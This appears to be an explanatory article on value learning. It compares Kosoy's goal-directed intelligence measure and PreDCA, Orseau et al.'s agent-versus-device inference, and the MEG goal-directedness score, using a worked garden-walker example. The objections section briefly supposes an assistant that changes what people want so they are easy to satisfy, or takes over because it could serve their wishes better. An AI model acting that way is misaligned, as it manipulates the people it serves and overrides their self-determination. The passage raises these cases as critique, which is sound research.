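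The model also assumes that speakers describe the most efficient plan, although Ying and colleagues point out that real speakers forget steps or have a less efficient plan in mind. They also noticed that the model's inferences could go wrong when the human stood still for a few extra time steps. A Boltzmann-rational agent has little reason to pause, but someone who can do only a limited amount of search might be thinking.

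## Which assumptions about agents could single out a utility function?

If an agent's planner could be anything, every reward function fits every policy. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't reliably rule out absurd ones. Several researchers have tried to rule these out by defining what it takes for a policy to pursue a utility function, so that an agent can't count as pursuing something it ignores or is bad at getting.

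### Doing well by a simple standard

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure that leaves out the planner altogether. It compares the length of a description of what the agent wants with the length of the shortest policy that would get as much of it. Given beliefs ζ about the world, a policy π pursues a utility function U to degree

g = min K(π′) − K(U) − D(ζ)

where K is Kolmogorov complexity in bits and the minimum runs over every policy π′ that can expect at least as much utility as π. D(ζ) is a charge for beliefs that depart from a standard prior over possible worlds. Without it, an observer could explain any policy by supposing that the agent expects a catastrophe if it does anything else.

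Kosoy calls this *goal-directed intelligence*. Suppose a walker has a policy that covers thousands of gardens. In this table the lengths are invented and D(ζ) is 0.

| Utility function | Its length | Shortest policy that does at least as well | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the gates quickly and spare the flowers | 300 | 5,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 for whatever the walker does, 0 for anything else | 5,010 | 5,000 | −10 |
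| 0 for everything | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| −1 for whatever the walker does, 0 for anything else | 5,015 | 20 | −4,995 |
| Avoid the gates, waste time and trample the flowers | 305 | 20 | −285 |

A reward that copies the policy is as long as the policy, so subtracting its length from the policy's leaves nothing. If the reward is always 0, every policy does equally well, including "always step east", which takes only 20 bits to describe. The walker scores very badly on the two reversed rewards, so "always step east" does at least as well on them. Only the sensible utility function is both short to state and hard to satisfy.

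Kosoy points out a difficulty with the 5,000 in the top row. "Do whatever is best for U, given ζ" is also a policy, and its description is barely longer than those of U and ζ combined. If the compute used for planning isn't counted, this policy does at least as well as the walker, so the 5,000 shrinks to little more than 300 and g is close to zero.

Kosoy has suggested two ways to avoid this problem. One is to penalize programs for time and memory as well as length, on a scale where searching through all strings of n bits adds about the same penalty as storing n bits. This penalizes the short program for its planning. The other is to give the agent beliefs that assign some probability to every computable world, because no program can plan perfectly with such beliefs. In both versions, g is large only when a goal is much harder to achieve than to state. Choosing among three routes to a gate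 takes almost no planning, so that choice alone is hardly evidence of any goal.

### Inferring a user's wishes

PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, is Kosoy's proposal for an AI that uses such a measure to work out what its user wants. It relies on Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory of how an AI could tell from its beliefs about the universe which programs the universe is running. A person's decision-making counts as one of these programs. The AI then takes four steps:

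1. It finds its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The person who switched it on is one, and so is a cat that could have chewed through the cable.
2. It picks out the user, for example by looking for a precursor that resembles a human and whose actions affect the AI almost at once.
3. It infers the user's utility function from the policy the user had before the AI existed. The AI therefore can't make its task easier by changing what the user wants.
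4. It chooses the actions that are best by that utility function.

The third step uses the formula

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well as the user's, judged by U)

which favors utility functions that are short and that the user is unusually good at satisfying. If the prior over random policies halves the probability for every extra bit of length, the shortest successful policies make up most of the denominator. The formula then ranks utility functions in roughly the same order as g does.

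*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) adapts this formula for an AI with a separate model of the world. The AI would use the user's recorded actions and everything in that model that bears on what the user would do, including psychology and neuroscience. The paper argues that the formula will treat a bounded agent's irrationality as lower intelligence, because writing every mistake into the utility function would make the function longer. The only implementation so far is a toy example with very few utility functions, policies and environments.

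### Agent or device?

An observer may also ask whether a goal is a useful explanation at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A *device* maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* has a goal and takes the best action for it, apart from a proportion ε of random mistakes. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand,

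P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all goals and values of ε, and M_device is its probability averaged over all devices. A planner that follows a fixed policy whatever its rewards are is in effect a device. Here it competes openly with the agents and can't pass for an agent that wants nothing.

Orseau and colleagues tested whether an observer could tell agents from devices by watching a triangle move through a maze with four coloured balloons. A triangle that ran in circles, or that turned whenever it met a wall, was classed as almost certainly a device. One that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classed as an agent. Its path was almost 100,000 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description, because a simple device would hardly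 ever reach a balloon that is so hard to get to. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then went to another was classed as an agent only when the observer allowed for changes of goal.

Their method has the same problem as Kosoy's measure. If the prior counts only description length, a device can contain a general-purpose planner, so describing any agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also counts computing time, which greatly weakens this effect.

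### Goal-directedness as predictability

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a utility function helps to predict a policy. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(action) − log(1/n))]

where π_β is the policy of an entropy-regularised agent with utility function U, n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what the real agent does. Random guessing gives a score of 0. Because the formula tries every β, the observer doesn't have to assume how competent the agent is, and doubling U makes no difference.

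For example, suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19, and one that always does has 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG is the highest score among the candidate functions.

A constant utility function always scores 0, since it predicts random behaviour for every β. The score does not rule out a reversed utility function, because β can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention the simple remedy of making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance.

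A utility function that copies the policy would also get the top score. Utility is therefore allowed to depend only on chosen variables, such as the agent's position, that exclude its actions. The choice of variables serves the same purpose as the length of U in Kosoy's measure.

MEG was tested in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff along the top row, while wind pushes it an extra square upwards 30% of the time. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. The table shows the scores of agents that took the best action except in a proportion ε of cases.

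| ε | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall as the agent becomes more random, as they should. But for an agent that errs one time in ten, another utility function scores about ten times as high as the true one. This is probably because an entropy-regularised agent rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas these agents made mistakes beside the cliff as often as anywhere else. The true reward therefore predicted their behaviour badly at every β.

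With optimal agents, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9 as the goal grew from one square to four, since success at an easier task is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to achieve it. The best fitted score stayed between 32 and 35. The agents always went to the nearest part of the goal, so they looked as though they wanted only that part.

### Does any of them recover the weight on flowers?

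In a small test using the garden, the walker has V = 20, c = 1 and w = 3. On four trips out of five, it plans far enough ahead and takes the path around. On the fifth, its search stops too early, so it takes the shortcut and crosses the flowerbed. It never uses the footbridge.

For PreDCA's formula, we assume a random policy is drawn uniformly from all mixtures of the three routes. For *Agents and Devices*, we assume the observer sees ten trips, eight by the path and two across the flowerbed.

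| | w = 0 | w = 2.1 | w = 3 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policies that do at least as well | 43% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Probability of the ten trips for an agent with this w | 0.000008 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| MEG | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

None of the three methods picks out w = 3. PreDCA's formula and MEG both give a better score to w = 2.1, which makes the path and the flowerbed almost equally good. The walker would then sometimes cross the flowerbed because it hardly minds, rather than by mistake. The method of Orseau and colleagues doesn't favor 2.1, but it depends only on which route is best, so it can't distinguish 2.1 from 3 or 300.

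PreDCA's formula can also favor a simpler utility function combined with error. It favors w = 3 over w = 0 by a factor of about 11, or 3.4 bits. But a utility function that leaves out flowers is shorter, and if the damage term takes ten bits to write down, the formula favors the explanation that the walker doesn't care about flowers and is bad at hurrying. Four such gardens would raise the advantage of w = 3 to about 12 bits if random policies chose a new mixture in each. However, Kosoy's prior favors short policies, and "always take the path" is equally short for one garden or a thousand, so the evidence grows only if the gardens differ so much that no short rule reproduces the walker's choices.

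Observing the walker in different gardens also helps to correct the estimate w = 2.1. If a detour takes two and a half minutes and the walker still goes round on four trips out of five, a weight of 2.1 would imply that most of its choices are mistakes.

PreDCA's formula always gives more credit to a utility function that makes the user look more capable, and the walker would be flawless if w were exactly 2. As another correction, *Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests that the credit should probably fall again beyond some level of intelligence, since people are capable but not perfect. That would count against w = 2, but the observer would have to know in advance how capable walkers are.

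MEG has another problem here because it does not penalize complexity. If utility can be any function of the trip's length, a preference for six-minute walks that gives no weight to flowers explains this walker's behavior as well as w = 2.1 does.

Under the method in *Agents and Devices*, a planner with limited search can look like a device that doesn't plan, because its mistakes follow a pattern. If the observer considers only w = 0 and w = 3, the probability that the walker is an agent is 0.43 after ten trips and about 0.00002 after a hundred trips in the same proportions. Random mistakes would have led to the footbridge as often as to the flowerbed, so a device that usually takes the path and sometimes the shortcut fits better.

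### Objections and replies

One objection is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Kosoy replies that changing the language changes g by at most a constant, however complicated the behaviour is. This is reassuring when g is 4,700, but the constant could easily exceed the 12 bits of evidence for w = 3.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A search may find a short program, but it usually can't show that no shorter one exists. An observer who overlooks a short rule behind the walker's behaviour will overestimate g. Defenders of PreDCA reply that the AI only needs estimates that improve with time, just as people make reasonable guesses about mathematical statements they can't prove. This seems a fair answer in principle, but it doesn't show how good the estimates would be.

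Several utility functions may tie. Kosoy conjectured that this wouldn't matter for a sufficiently intelligent agent, because the best policy for one of the tied functions would be nearly the best for the others. Kosoy later thought that the formal statement was false but that another version might work. For less capable agents, Kosoy expects some ambiguity and suggests resolving it arbitrarily or cautiously. An arbitrary choice could do harm in the garden, because an assistant that settled on w = 2.1 would trample flowers to save two and a half minutes, which the walker wouldn't want.

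The inferred utility function may also be one that the person would reject. "Crush as few flowers as possible" describes the walker's goal briefly and fits every trip, but an assistant that took it literally could dig up the flowerbed so that there were no flowers left to crush. The walker might instead want the flowers to thrive, but that goal takes longer to describe and would lead to the same trips.

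*Finding Goals in the World Model* acknowledges that if people are not even approximately maximising a utility function, the method could return a simple one whose best outcome the user "wouldn't endorse". The paper considers it more likely that people are close enough, and treats the question as empirical. However, a mistake that everyone makes in the same way looks just like a preference, and *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that human biases may be too numerous and too systematic for even a very capable method to separate them from values.

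The theory behind PreDCA also restricts what an agent can want. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations, which roughly means that no world can be worse than no world at all. Many people can imagine fates worse than death, so the theory may exclude the utility function a person has, which would make it of little use for inferring that person's goals. Kosoy calls this restriction the strongest objection to the theory, and says every solution found so far requires accepting something philosophically strange.

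### Stating the assumptions openly

Kosoy has presented the conjecture about tied utility functions as opposing Armstrong's view that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. But the measure doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because that result applies to observers who assume nothing about the planner, and the measure assumes that agents are good at getting what they want. No observation of the walker could establish that assumption.

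Armstrong and Mindermann recommend looking for the smallest set of such *normative assumptions* that would let an observer infer the rest from data. They also show that an assumption about mistakes may not be enough. Suppose someone drugs the walker, who then tramples every flowerbed. The walker may still be rational and now enjoy trampling, or it may still want to spare the flowers while the drug overrides its choices. Both explanations fit its behaviour before and after it was drugged. An assistant that accepted the first explanation could satisfy people by making them want things that are easy to provide.

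PreDCA prevents this by using only the policy the user had before the AI existed, and that choice is itself a normative assumption. It doesn't prevent an assistant that knows the walker's original wishes from taking over because it could fulfil them better than the walker, who sometimes makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination, so an observer who thinks it matters has to add it as an assumption.

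One justification for a normative assumption could be that people share it, as they seem to share a presumption of good intentions. But people's judgments of what is rational vary, and a shared presumption can be wrong about a particular walker, such as one who enjoys trampling.

Another approach is to test the assumption on agents whose goals are known. *Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes using simple agents of this kind to set the balance between simplicity and intelligence. Success would support applying the assumption to people only to the extent that people resemble those agents.

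One reasonable assumption is that a choice the walker makes after a long search is better evidence of its values than one it makes after a short search. An observer who accepts this sets aside the trips across the flowerbed, provided there is some way to tell that the search stopped early. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a system could have advantages over studying its behaviour, though they consider the methods for doing so immature. An observer who can't look inside the walker could show it a map of the whole garden before it sets off. If it then always goes round the flowerbed, the crossings were probably lapses. The map can show that the walker chooses differently when it sees more, but the observer still has to assume that the better-informed choice better reflects its values.
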